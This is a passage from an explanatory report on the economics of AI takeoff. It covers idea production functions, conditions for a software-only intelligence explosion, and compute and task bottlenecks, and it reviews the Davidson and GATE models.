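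Diminishing returns enter through A^β. But K is growing too, and it grows faster as A rises.

To find the long-run result, suppose that technology grows at the rate c × A, where c is a number still to find. The left side of the equation is then proportional to A, so it also grows at the rate c × A. The right side grows at s × A + (1 − β) × c × A, because K grows at s × A and technology contributes the rest. The two sides match only if c = s ÷ β, so

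growth rate of A = s × A ÷ β

The economy moves towards this path from either side. If technology gets ahead of it, A^β slows research, and if technology falls behind, the growth of capital speeds research up. A larger β makes growth slower at every level of technology, but growth still rises with A, and A still reaches infinity at a finite date. The table uses the values from the earlier example, with 25% of output invested and A starting at 1/3, and leaves out depreciation.

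| β | Growth of technology at the start | Years until output grows 30% a year | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 23 | 36 |
| 7 | 1.2% | 57 | 84 |

Wear and tear on capital lengthens these periods. In the earlier version, with 5% of capital wearing out each year and β at about 3.1, output growth took about 41 years to reach 30%. Diminishing returns can therefore delay an explosion by decades, and a long enough delay would keep it out of a forecast that ends in 2100, just as a limit on growth would.

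Land weakens the result. But if land has an exponent of 0.1, the earlier test of accumulable inputs still implies accelerating growth as long as β is below 10. Even Bloom and colleagues' highest estimate for corn, 7.2, is below that limit. Without automation, β would have to be below about 1.7, so the American figure of 3.1 prevents acceleration now but would not after full automation.

Roodman makes a similar argument about the past. He calls the conflict between falling returns to research and accelerating growth "somewhat more apparent than real", because capital, labour and technology together can still have increasing returns.

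All of this assumes that AI can do research. If some essential step needs people, a richer economy can spend more on research, but much of the extra money will go to higher pay for the same researchers. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort as research spending divided by wages, so measured effort would hardly rise.

### Better software on the same chips

Many people who work on AI are more interested in a smaller feedback loop that needs no new factories. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems that are good at AI research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which add to it again.

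Let A now stand for algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the number of chips is fixed, and that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to A, and

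growth rate of A = constant × A^λ ÷ A^(1 − φ)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than 1 − φ, or equivalently, if the returns to research, r = λ / (1 − φ), are above 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, and r is the number of further doublings of efficiency that the larger workforce eventually produces.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite after about 41 months. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If r is 0.5, the second doubling takes 24 months, the third takes 48, and progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the work. I. J. Good's claim that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion therefore holds only under a further condition, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

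The threshold is higher here than for the whole economy because research gets no help from a growing stock of capital. The American economy's r of 0.32 is far below the threshold of 1, but Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 for computer chips gives an r of 5. The answer therefore depends on whether the returns to research on AI software are more like those for chips or those for the whole economy.

The derivation also treats more copies of an AI researcher as equivalent to better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher on language models. It proposes instead to separate two kinds of progress. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, while greater efficiency lets a given number of chips do more of the tasks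 that AI can already do. Greater efficiency has the same effect as adding more automated researchers, and does not help with tasks that none of them can do.

### Estimates for software

When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of both. The number of staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more, partly because researchers infer it from the improvement that computing power does not explain, as economists infer TFP. The table shows the r implied by each estimate if research effort triples or doubles every year.

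| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | r if effort triples | r if effort doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Values of r range from well below 1 to well above it. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain and a threefold rise in effort, which puts r at 1, the borderline. They add that *Estimating Idea Production* and a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson both found φ below 1 for software, so better software does not accelerate its own improvement unless it also adds to research effort.

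Forethought, the research organisation that published Eth and Davidson's report, estimates a roughly 50% chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress. This estimate is a judgement, but the figures above do not support much more confidence in either direction.

r may also change. The formula uses a constant λ, which means that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up research by the same proportion. An article published by Epoch AI argues that this is implausible when automation makes the number of researchers explode, because people can divide a project into only so many useful pieces that proceed at the same time. If λ falls as the workforce grows, r falls with it, and an acceleration could start and then fade. The article still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, probably a later one.

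### Experiments need computing power

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If the number of chips stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power for testing ideas. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this objection in a 2025 paper.

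This changes the condition on r. Suppose research effort depends on thinking and experiments, and a 1% rise in thinking alone always raises research effort by w%. When efficiency doubles, research effort rises by a factor of 2^w instead of 2, so growth accelerates only if r × w is above 1. If w is 0.5, r has to be above 2. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training leading models. If w equaled that share, r would have to be above about 3. If thinking and experiments have to grow in fixed proportion, extra thinking alone soon adds nothing, and no value of r is high enough.

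Better algorithms might also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency let researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, the number of experiments would grow along with the amount of thinking, and the original threshold of 1 would apply again. But researchers may have to test their ideas on models close to the size of the largest ones, which keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need larger experiments.

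Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to measure how easily one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. They cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power on experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. This shows that the company relies heavily on experiments, but not whether it could manage with fewer if it had a thousand times as many researchers. The most direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues consider this expensive. They suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

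Computing power may limit progress in a second way. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms improved faster for large models than for small ones, which is why the table has separate figures for the two. In an extreme version of this, capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the level of algorithms, A. If T stays at 100, capability rises from 5,000 to 10,000 as A goes from 50 to 100, and further improvements in algorithms add nothing. But companies may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they were building ever larger ones. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for other kinds.

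Training data could also run short, and AI may be good at only some of the work. Suppose a training process has two parts that each take half the computing power. If AI cuts one part to almost no computing power and leaves the other unchanged, total efficiency roughly doubles and then stops improving. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and note that many observers think AI agents are still taking only the low-hanging fruit. If so, rapid early gains would be a poor guide to later progress.

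### Several loops together

Other technologies may improve alongside software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies an economy with several research sectors, in which two kinds of feedback work against diminishing returns. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research.

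The software and chip loops reinforce each other, as a simplified case shows. Suppose AI does all the research on both, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Research effort then grows at the sum of the two growth rates. Software and chips each grow r times as fast as research effort, with a separate r for each. Growth accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1. If r is 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chips, growth would fade with either loop alone but accelerate with both.

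Forethought estimates a 65% or so chance that better chip technology alone could sustain an acceleration. It gives about 80% for producing more chips, and higher odds for all three loops combined. The two chip loops are stronger than the software loop but slower, because people have to design, build and equip the factories. Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their main calculation partly for this reason.

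In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change the result if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. The simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, so it does not give a calendar date. The result also depends on how hard ideas are to find in each sector, which the estimates above leave very uncertain for software.

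### What AI added to AI research by 2026

No AI company has fully automated its research, so the more immediate question is how strong the feedback is now. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would accelerate if the number of people and chips stopped growing. Their condition has three parts:

returns to research × research effort gained from better AI × better AI gained from better algorithms > 1

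Each part is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If AI did all the research and doubling efficiency doubled the number of researchers, the product of the last two parts would be 1, and the condition would reduce to r > 1.

They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Doubling training compute has been associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. If r is 1, a 4.5-point rise would have to double research effort, or increase it by roughly 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so the company would meet the condition if its research were 15% more productive with the newer model than with the older one.

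Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at no more than about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers, and one well-known trial found that it slowed them down. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, although they seem to be strengthening.

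This conclusion is sensitive in both directions:

- The fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers in another survey put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only about 2–4% per point.
- The gain applies to people's work, which is only part of research effort, so the true figure should be lower still.
- The average since early 2025 hides any recent increase, and newer models have probably added more per point than older ones did.
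- If r were 1.8 or more, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. The tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress gives an r of 2.1 when effort triples.

In a July note, two of the authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026). METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

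The companies' own figures in the table show a steep rise in the use of AI, but no outside body has confirmed any of them. Anthropic's first three figures come from its *When AI builds itself* (2026). The share of code comes secondhand from *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of spending per researcher.

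| Company | Self-reported measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its code that Claude wrote | Under 5% before its coding agent | 80% |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 |
| Anthropic | How often Claude made a better research decision than a person | 50%, models from 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Engineers' estimate of their own productivity gain | None | About fourfold |
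| OpenAI | Median daily spending on AI per researcher | Near zero, February 2026 | About $600, late August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing power that its coding agents use | Level in early 2026 | 100 times as high, July 2026 |

Most of these figures measure how much AI the companies use or how much code they produce, not how fast their algorithms improve. Engineers can merge eight times as many lines of code without making eight times as much progress, especially if AI writes longer programs. A higher bill may reflect a more expensive model. Willison guesses that spending jumped in late July because staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The figures on research decisions come closest to measuring research ability, but they cover individual choices rather than whole projects.

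The rise in spending also makes r harder to estimate. If computing power for AI researchers has grown 100-fold in six months, total research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If so, r is below 1 unless algorithmic progress has sped up to match. Cunningham and colleagues kept the threefold figure because AI researchers probably still account for a small share of research spending, but no company publishes that share.

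METR has tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, contestants made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, and METR estimates that each 1% gain takes people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. This is one small contest, and starting from a late record leaves few easy gains, but the test measures improvement in an algorithm, which most of the companies' figures do not.

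Benjamin Jones (2025) proposes measuring AI's effect on any field of research by the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. AI could perform more tasks, more productively and with weaker bottlenecks, in software than in other fields. A program can quickly check whether an algorithm runs faster, whereas a new drug must go through trials. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output but do not feed back into AI research. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster without output accelerating.

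## How does the compute-centric takeoff model work, and how was it received?

The software and chip loops run faster when people spend more on AI, and richer economies can spend more. Davidson's (2023) *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* combines software, chips and spending in one computer simulation, the Full Takeoff Model. Davidson describes it as Yudkowsky's 2013 framework with quantitative predictions. Epoch AI programmed the model and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, introduced a website where anyone can change the inputs.

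### Takeoff speed and arrival date

Davidson asks how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, and calls this the takeoff speed. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at a leak and deciding how to fix it. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

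AI could "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable, if organisations could adapt within a year, and if there were enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. The model measures the share of tasks that AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone uses it for them. If that share reached 20%, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output, because workers earn about half of the world's $100 trillion. In 2023 Davidson put the share below 1%, based on an AI market of $10–100 billion.

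Takeoff speed is a separate question from when AI can do everything. Someone could expect full automation in 2035 after a ten-year takeoff, or in 2060 after a takeoff of a few months. But each affects the other. Suppose full automation requires a fixed amount of computing power. If AI becomes useful long before that point, takeoff is slow, but the useful AI has years to speed up research, so full automation comes sooner. If AI is of little use until just before that point, takeoff is fast but starts late.

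Takeoff can also be defined by growth in output. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* cites Paul Christiano's definition, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. In Roodman's data, every doubling since 1913 took more than half as long as the one before. Davidson's best guess was that a couple of future doublings would take only a third or a quarter as long as the previous one. He still preferred to measure takeoff by AI's abilities, because output may not respond until long after AI has become dangerous.

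### From computing power to tasks

The model assumes that some enormous amount of computation would have been enough to train AI to do every cognitive task with the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms only reduce the amount. Davidson therefore counts effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. For the largest training run in the world,

effective compute = software efficiency × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

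Davidson's central estimate is that AI needs 10^36 calculations to learn every cognitive task, a figure close to Cotra's, and 10^32 to learn 20% of them. The largest training run when he wrote had used about 3 × 10^24. The 10,000-fold difference between 10^32 and 10^36 is the distance that AI has to cross during takeoff. He thought anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold was plausible, because the evidence is weak and points in different directions:

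- OpenAI used about 300 times as much computation to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which makes it about 90,000-fold.
- A person with a 10% larger brain scores about 5 IQ points higher on average. A brain ten times larger would then score about 120 points higher, which seems enough to cross the gap. Matching that increase would take 10 to 100 times as much training.
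- If 20% of tasks need only training on problems that take seconds, but the rest need training on problems that take months, the gap exceeds 100,000-fold.
- Companies have to reorganise work before they can automate part of a job. AI might therefore be close to full ability before it is much use, which would make the gap smaller.

Davidson himself calls the brain extrapolation heroic. It takes a pattern found among people whose brains differ modestly in size and extends it to a tenfold difference.

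### One year in the simulation

Suppose the largest training run has just reached 10^32, so that AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. The model first calculates whether the world has enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks, and there are nearly always enough. Davidson calculates that by the time anyone trains AI that can perform every cognitive task, there would be enough chips to run about 10 trillion copies of it.

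When AI takes over 20% of tasks, the workers who did them move to the other 80%, which then have 1.25 times as much labour as before. If the amount of work done on the automated tasks also rises 1.25-fold, so does total output. Running more AI raises output further, but the tasks people still do limit the gain. With Davidson's elasticity of substitution of two thirds, unlimited AI could raise output to at most 1.25³, or 1.95, times its original level. When AI does half of all tasks, the same calculation gives a range of 2 to 8 times.

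The model also assigns some tasks only to machines and equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing all cognitive work would raise output only about sixfold until people built more equipment, though the full text gives fourfold.

The same formula applies to research on chips and software, where automating 20% of tasks multiplies research effort by 1.25 to 1.95. Davidson assumes that AI can take over this research somewhat earlier than other work. When AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, it might already be able to do 40% of tasks in this research, which would multiply effort by 1.7 to 4.6.

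Idea production functions then turn research effort into progress. For software, Davidson uses returns to research (r) of 1.25, measured against the total of all past research. If human researchers alone would have added a quarter to that total during the year, software would have become 32% more efficient. If AI doubles the year's research, the total rises by half, and software becomes 66% more efficient. (The full model subtracts something for duplicated work.)

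Chips have a much higher r, about 5, but extra spending takes longer to have an effect because one year's research is small compared with all past research. If growth in annual spending on chip research rises from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending starts growing faster than 10% a year only after about eight years.

Finally, the model sets the budget for the next training run. If the economy grows by 7% instead of 3%, the budget's growth rate rises by four percentage points. But at first, most of the increase comes from using a larger share of the world's chips in a single run. Davidson assumes that share roughly triples every year until it reaches a limit, after which spending doubles about every three years. The size of the next run is the product of software efficiency, calculations per dollar and dollars spent, and the larger run lets AI perform more tasks.

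### Which inputs come from growth economics

| Input | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed to train AI for every cognitive task | 10^36 | Cotra's comparisons with brains and evolution |
| Gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | 10,000-fold | Brains, language models and judgement |
| Returns to chip research (r) | about 5 | Past spending and chip performance |
| Returns to software research (r) | 1.25 | Past progress and a "shaky" estimate of spending |
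| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 2/3 | Weakly relevant studies |
| Growth of human research after investors "wake up" | 17% a year for chips, 25% for software | Other research booms and judgement |
| When investors wake up | AI can automate 6% of tasks | Judgement |

The model takes its idea production functions and its rules for combining tasks from growth economics, and Davidson says these rules most resemble those in Hanson's paper on machine intelligence. But the speed of takeoff depends largely on how many tasks AI can do after a training run of a given size, which no growth theory predicts, and on how investors respond, which the model represents with an assumption Davidson calls "hacky."

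The model also leaves out AI speeding up research across the economy, which was central to his 2021 report. In the model, AI speeds up research only on chips and software, and all other technology improves at a fixed rate. Output therefore accelerates because AI does more of the work, without any speedup in medical or industrial research.

### A takeoff of about three years

A simple calculation with rising investment and no help from AI gives a takeoff of about eight years. The full model, which has more bottlenecks, gives about 12 years without AI's help and about five with it.

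Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the inputs at random from their plausible ranges. The median takeoff lasted just under three years. It was shorter than five years for two reasons. First, he redrew any set of inputs which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which ruled out many wide gaps and lowered the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. Second, some runs made AI research much easier to automate than other work.

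The table compares these results with Davidson's personal estimates and with a second set of runs, in which the computation needed for full automation has a median of 10^31. The takeoff figures cover only runs that reach full automation by 2100.

| Result | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff in years, Cotra's requirements | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Takeoff in years, lower requirements | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
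| Takeoff in years, Davidson's own view | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Year of full automation, Cotra's requirements | 2029 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| Year of full automation, lower requirements | 2027 | 2033 | 2054 |

The amount of computation needed for full automation matters most. If it is low, the gap must also be small, because it cannot be wider than the distance from today's training runs to full automation. Companies would also start to cross the gap while a single run still used a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross much of it by using more chips. The next most important factors are, in order, the size of the gap, the penalty for adding more researchers to the same problem, and the returns to software research.

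The model also predicts world output. In the median run, output doubles every 21 years (growth of about 3% a year) a decade before full automation, as it does now. It doubles every 8.4 years (about 9%) five years before, every 2.4 years (about 33%) two years before, and every 0.7 years (about 170%) one year before. Explosive growth would begin about two years before AI could do every cognitive task. Davidson thinks the growth rates are too high, because the model assumes that people put AI to work as soon as it can do a task.

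He expected AI to far surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks within a year after that. Human researchers already double the efficiency of AI software roughly every year, so if AI multiplied the cognitive work on software by more than ten, the next doubling might take a month or less. This forecast depends heavily on the returns to software research, and estimates of those returns fall on both sides of the threshold.

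### Objections and responses

Fewer academic economists commented on this report than on the one from 2021. Of the 27 people Davidson thanks for feedback, only Korinek and Growiec are professors of economics. Most of the others work on AI, including Yudkowsky, Christiano and Cotra. Ben Garfinkel, who had criticised the argument from ancient growth, hosted a seminar on the draft in March 2023. GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* has a recording.

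Scott Alexander explained the report for a wider audience on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He had previously called this kind of scenario a "slow" takeoff, but he accepted Davidson's view that the name was misleading. He compared the forecast to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but the descent is fast and terrifying.

Davidson also made the best case he could against his own result. AI took decades to progress from amateur to champion in chess, Go and draughts. Such slow progress in a single game is a reason to doubt that AI will cross the human range in most paid work in less than ten years. He offered several possible answers. Investment in those games grew slowly, many of the programs used older methods, and AI did not help with the research. Professional players also differ less in skill than players in general, and his forecast concerns paid work. The last reply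 is reasonable, but the economy includes many more kinds of work than a board game, so AI could still be far better at some tasks than at others for a long time.

The model also leaves out shortages of training data, delays in moving people to new work, and sudden jumps in AI ability, which affect the forecast in different directions. To allow for these, Davidson added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff within a year and made other takeoffs about 30% longer. This leaves his median at three years but widens the range considerably.

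### GATE, where investment is a choice

Epoch AI released its own model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), adopts Davidson's link between effective compute and the share of tasks that AI can do, and takes its requirement for full automation, 10^36.5, from Cotra. The main change is that a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker common in economics, chooses investment, which no longer follows an assumed path. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, chips, research and ordinary equipment to give people the best consumption over their lifetimes.

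Chips cost the planner more the faster it expands the supply. With the default inputs, increasing the world's stock by a tenth in a year costs about a third more than the normal price, and doubling it in a year costs ten times the normal price. Research also slows as technology approaches physical limits. In the model, chips can become at most 100,000 times as efficient as in 2025, and this limit halves their rate of improvement by the time they are about 300 times as efficient.

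AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer, and Davidson's model also allows for this. In GATE, using 100,000 times as much computation per task has the same effect as making the training run about 300 times larger.

In the model, all technology outside AI stays constant, so growth comes only from adding AI workers and equipment. After full automation, the growth rate levels off, as in the Y = AK model. The model can therefore produce very fast growth without relying on an idea production function for the whole economy, whose exponents are very uncertain. The Epoch team considered letting AI improve technology in general, but output would then often become infinite at a finite date, and the planner's best choice would be hard to calculate.

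Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default inputs, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI can do 50% to 70% of them. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, slightly below Davidson's, so human tasks hold output back, but less than they had expected.

They then added three assumptions that slow growth: companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers whose tasks AI takes over never find new ones. Even with all three, growth in the model is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

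The default version also predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Its planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output, because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and the planner knows for certain that enough computing power will automate all of their work. Adding doubts about automation and weaker incentives for research lowers the figure only to about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, though they admit that investors may see something the model lacks. They are confident only that it is unjustified to be nearly certain about whether explosive growth will happen.

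The investment result casts the most doubt on GATE's dates. It also casts doubt on the link between automation and growth, because output rises by 20% a year at 30% automation only if people build AI workers on an enormous scale.

Economists were more involved in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). In the announcement, the team thanks Charles Jones, Tyler Cowen and Korinek for their feedback and the economist Ben Golub for an extensive review. Epoch AI published Golub's review, in which he calls the model impressive and recommends publication in an economics journal. He praises its distinction between better software, which improves every existing chip, and better hardware, which helps only new ones.

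His main reservation is that GATE holds constant how well people and AI complement each other, when this will probably change as AI improves. For example, AI that starts out doing routine work for experts could end up managing or replacing them. He also doubts that "accumulating labour" is the right description, because companies switch copies of an AI on and off as needed, while they accumulate algorithms and specialised equipment.

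The hosts of an economics podcast were more sceptical, writing in Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* that the 23% forecast astonished them.

### The assumptions in 2026

GATE's default path has already proved wrong. World output is still growing by about 3% a year, and AI investment has not reached a quarter of output. In a 2025 review of its work, Epoch AI still listed fitting the model to real-world data as a future task.

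Davidson's assumptions about the pace of AI development have proved too low. The table compares them with the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected in 2026.

| Quantity | Davidson's assumption, growth per year | Estimate by 2026, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of AI software | 1.3-fold, from human research alone | 1.5- to 10-fold, about 3-fold for initial training |
| Computing power of the world's chips | 1.6-fold at first, from spending and better chips | 3.3-fold, AI chips only |
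| People working on AI software | 1.2- to 1.25-fold | 2- to 3-fold, leading companies only |

The comparison is rough. Davidson based his figure for chips on the revenue of the whole semiconductor industry, so factories that switch from other chips to AI chips raise the other figure but not his. He also deliberately chose a low rate for software and noted that a higher one would bring full automation forward by two to five years and shorten takeoff.

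If the largest training run grew as fast as the stock of AI chips, and software improved threefold a year, effective compute would rise tenfold a year. GATE puts the largest run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At tenfold growth a year, the largest run would reach 10^32 FLOP, the amount Davidson estimates is needed to automate 20% of tasks, in about 2031. His best-guess simulation reaches that stage around 2039.

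But the stock of chips cannot grow that fast for so long. Six years of 3.3-fold growth would multiply it about 1,300 times. If chips became 1.3 times as efficient each year, spending would have to rise about 270-fold. Starting from the $200 billion a year that GATE assumes, that would be about half of the world's present output. Either growth in spending slows well before 2031, or AI will already have made the economy much larger.

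The share of tasks that AI can automate is harder to check, because nobody measures it directly. Davidson's formula gives a rough estimate for AI research from the productivity gains that technical workers report. A twofold gain corresponds to automating between 21% and 50% of tasks, and the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic to between 37% and 75%. The reported gains are probably too high, but the estimates fit Davidson's assumption that AI research would be automated earlier than the rest of the economy.

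## How far do bottlenecks slow an explosion?

In GATE and in Davidson's simulation, the tasks that people still do hold back output, yet growth becomes explosive before or around full automation. Many growth economists think these models understate how much such tasks slow growth. They expect tasks to replace one another less easily than the models assume, and the last human tasks to take decades to automate. Benjamin Jones raised this objection in his review of Davidson's report, and Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, have since quantified it.

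### Essential tasks

Suppose that production takes many tasks, and write Y₁, Y₂ and so on for how much of each task gets done. Economists often combine them into total output Y like this:

Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and a negative power of a huge number is almost zero. A task that machines can do without limit therefore drops out of the sum, and the other tasks determine output.

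The case σ = 0.5 is the easiest to work by hand, because ρ is then −1 and the formula becomes

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …

With two tasks and 10 units of each, total output is 5. If a machine then does the first task without limit, total output rises to a limit of 10, and any further growth has to come from the second task. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the tasks, were 1 or more, unlimited output of one task would make total output unlimited too.

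Economists call the tasks that hold output back weak links. Michael Kremer, whose population model is described above, built a well-known model of weak links in 1993 and named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

How far bottlenecks slow an explosion depends heavily on σ, which nobody can observe directly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use 0.3. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these are upper limits for σ, because part of the replacement these studies measure comes from firms automating more tasks.

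They also point to computers. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. This is good evidence that σ was below 1 for the tasks that computers did in those years. It is weaker evidence of how quickly computers will take on new tasks, which is a separate question in the model.

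### Infinite software

Jones and Tonetti calculate what unlimited output of some tasks would be worth. If those tasks now account for a share s of all spending, then

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American output. With σ at 0.5 the exponent is 1, so infinitely good software would make the country 1 ÷ 0.98 times as rich, a gain of 2%. About two thirds of output goes to workers, and Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive work that earns half of that share, or one third of output. With σ at 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth.

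The formula holds everything else constant, including the people and equipment that used to do the automated work. If they moved to the remaining tasks, as workers do in Davidson's simulation, and were as productive as those already there, the exponent would be 1 ÷ (1 − σ). The table compares the two cases.

| σ | Infinite software, nothing moves | Infinite software, freed inputs move | A third of the economy, nothing moves | A third of the economy, freed inputs move |
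|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 14% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 8% | 238% | 406% |

The difference is small for software but large for cognitive work. The realistic answer for cognitive work probably lies in between, since a displaced accountant can retrain as a nurse or an electrician but may not be a good one. Spread over ten years, a gain of 19% adds under 2 percentage points a year to growth, and a gain of 78% adds about 6. By comparison, growth of 30% a year for ten years would raise output about fourteenfold.

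Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that output could rise a hundredfold if machines took over 90% of tasks. The same arithmetic explains much of their disagreement with the sceptics. With σ at 0.5 and workers free to move to the remaining tasks, the formula gives a factor of 100. With σ at 0.3 it gives 27, or 2.7 if workers also stay in their original tasks.

### Automation with steady growth

In these calculations, AI automates a fixed set of tasks once. Aghion and colleagues asked what happens when the set keeps growing. They treated AI as the latest stage of a process of automation that began more than 200 years ago.

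In their model machines do a share β of all tasks, people do the rest, and β rises at a pace that the model assumes. Automation has two opposite effects. It spreads the existing machines over more tasks, which leaves fewer for each. It also concentrates workers on fewer tasks, so that each of those gets more labour. Because every task is essential, the second effect is the same as if all workers had become more productive by a factor of

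(1 ÷ (1 − β))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Suppose that machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year and σ is 0.5. The factor then grows steadily at about 4% a year. After a century people do 13% of the tasks they started with, and after two centuries less than 2%, but output per person grows no faster than before. An economy can therefore automate nearly all its tasks without growing faster, which may be why growth has stayed steady through 150 years of electricity, engines and computers.

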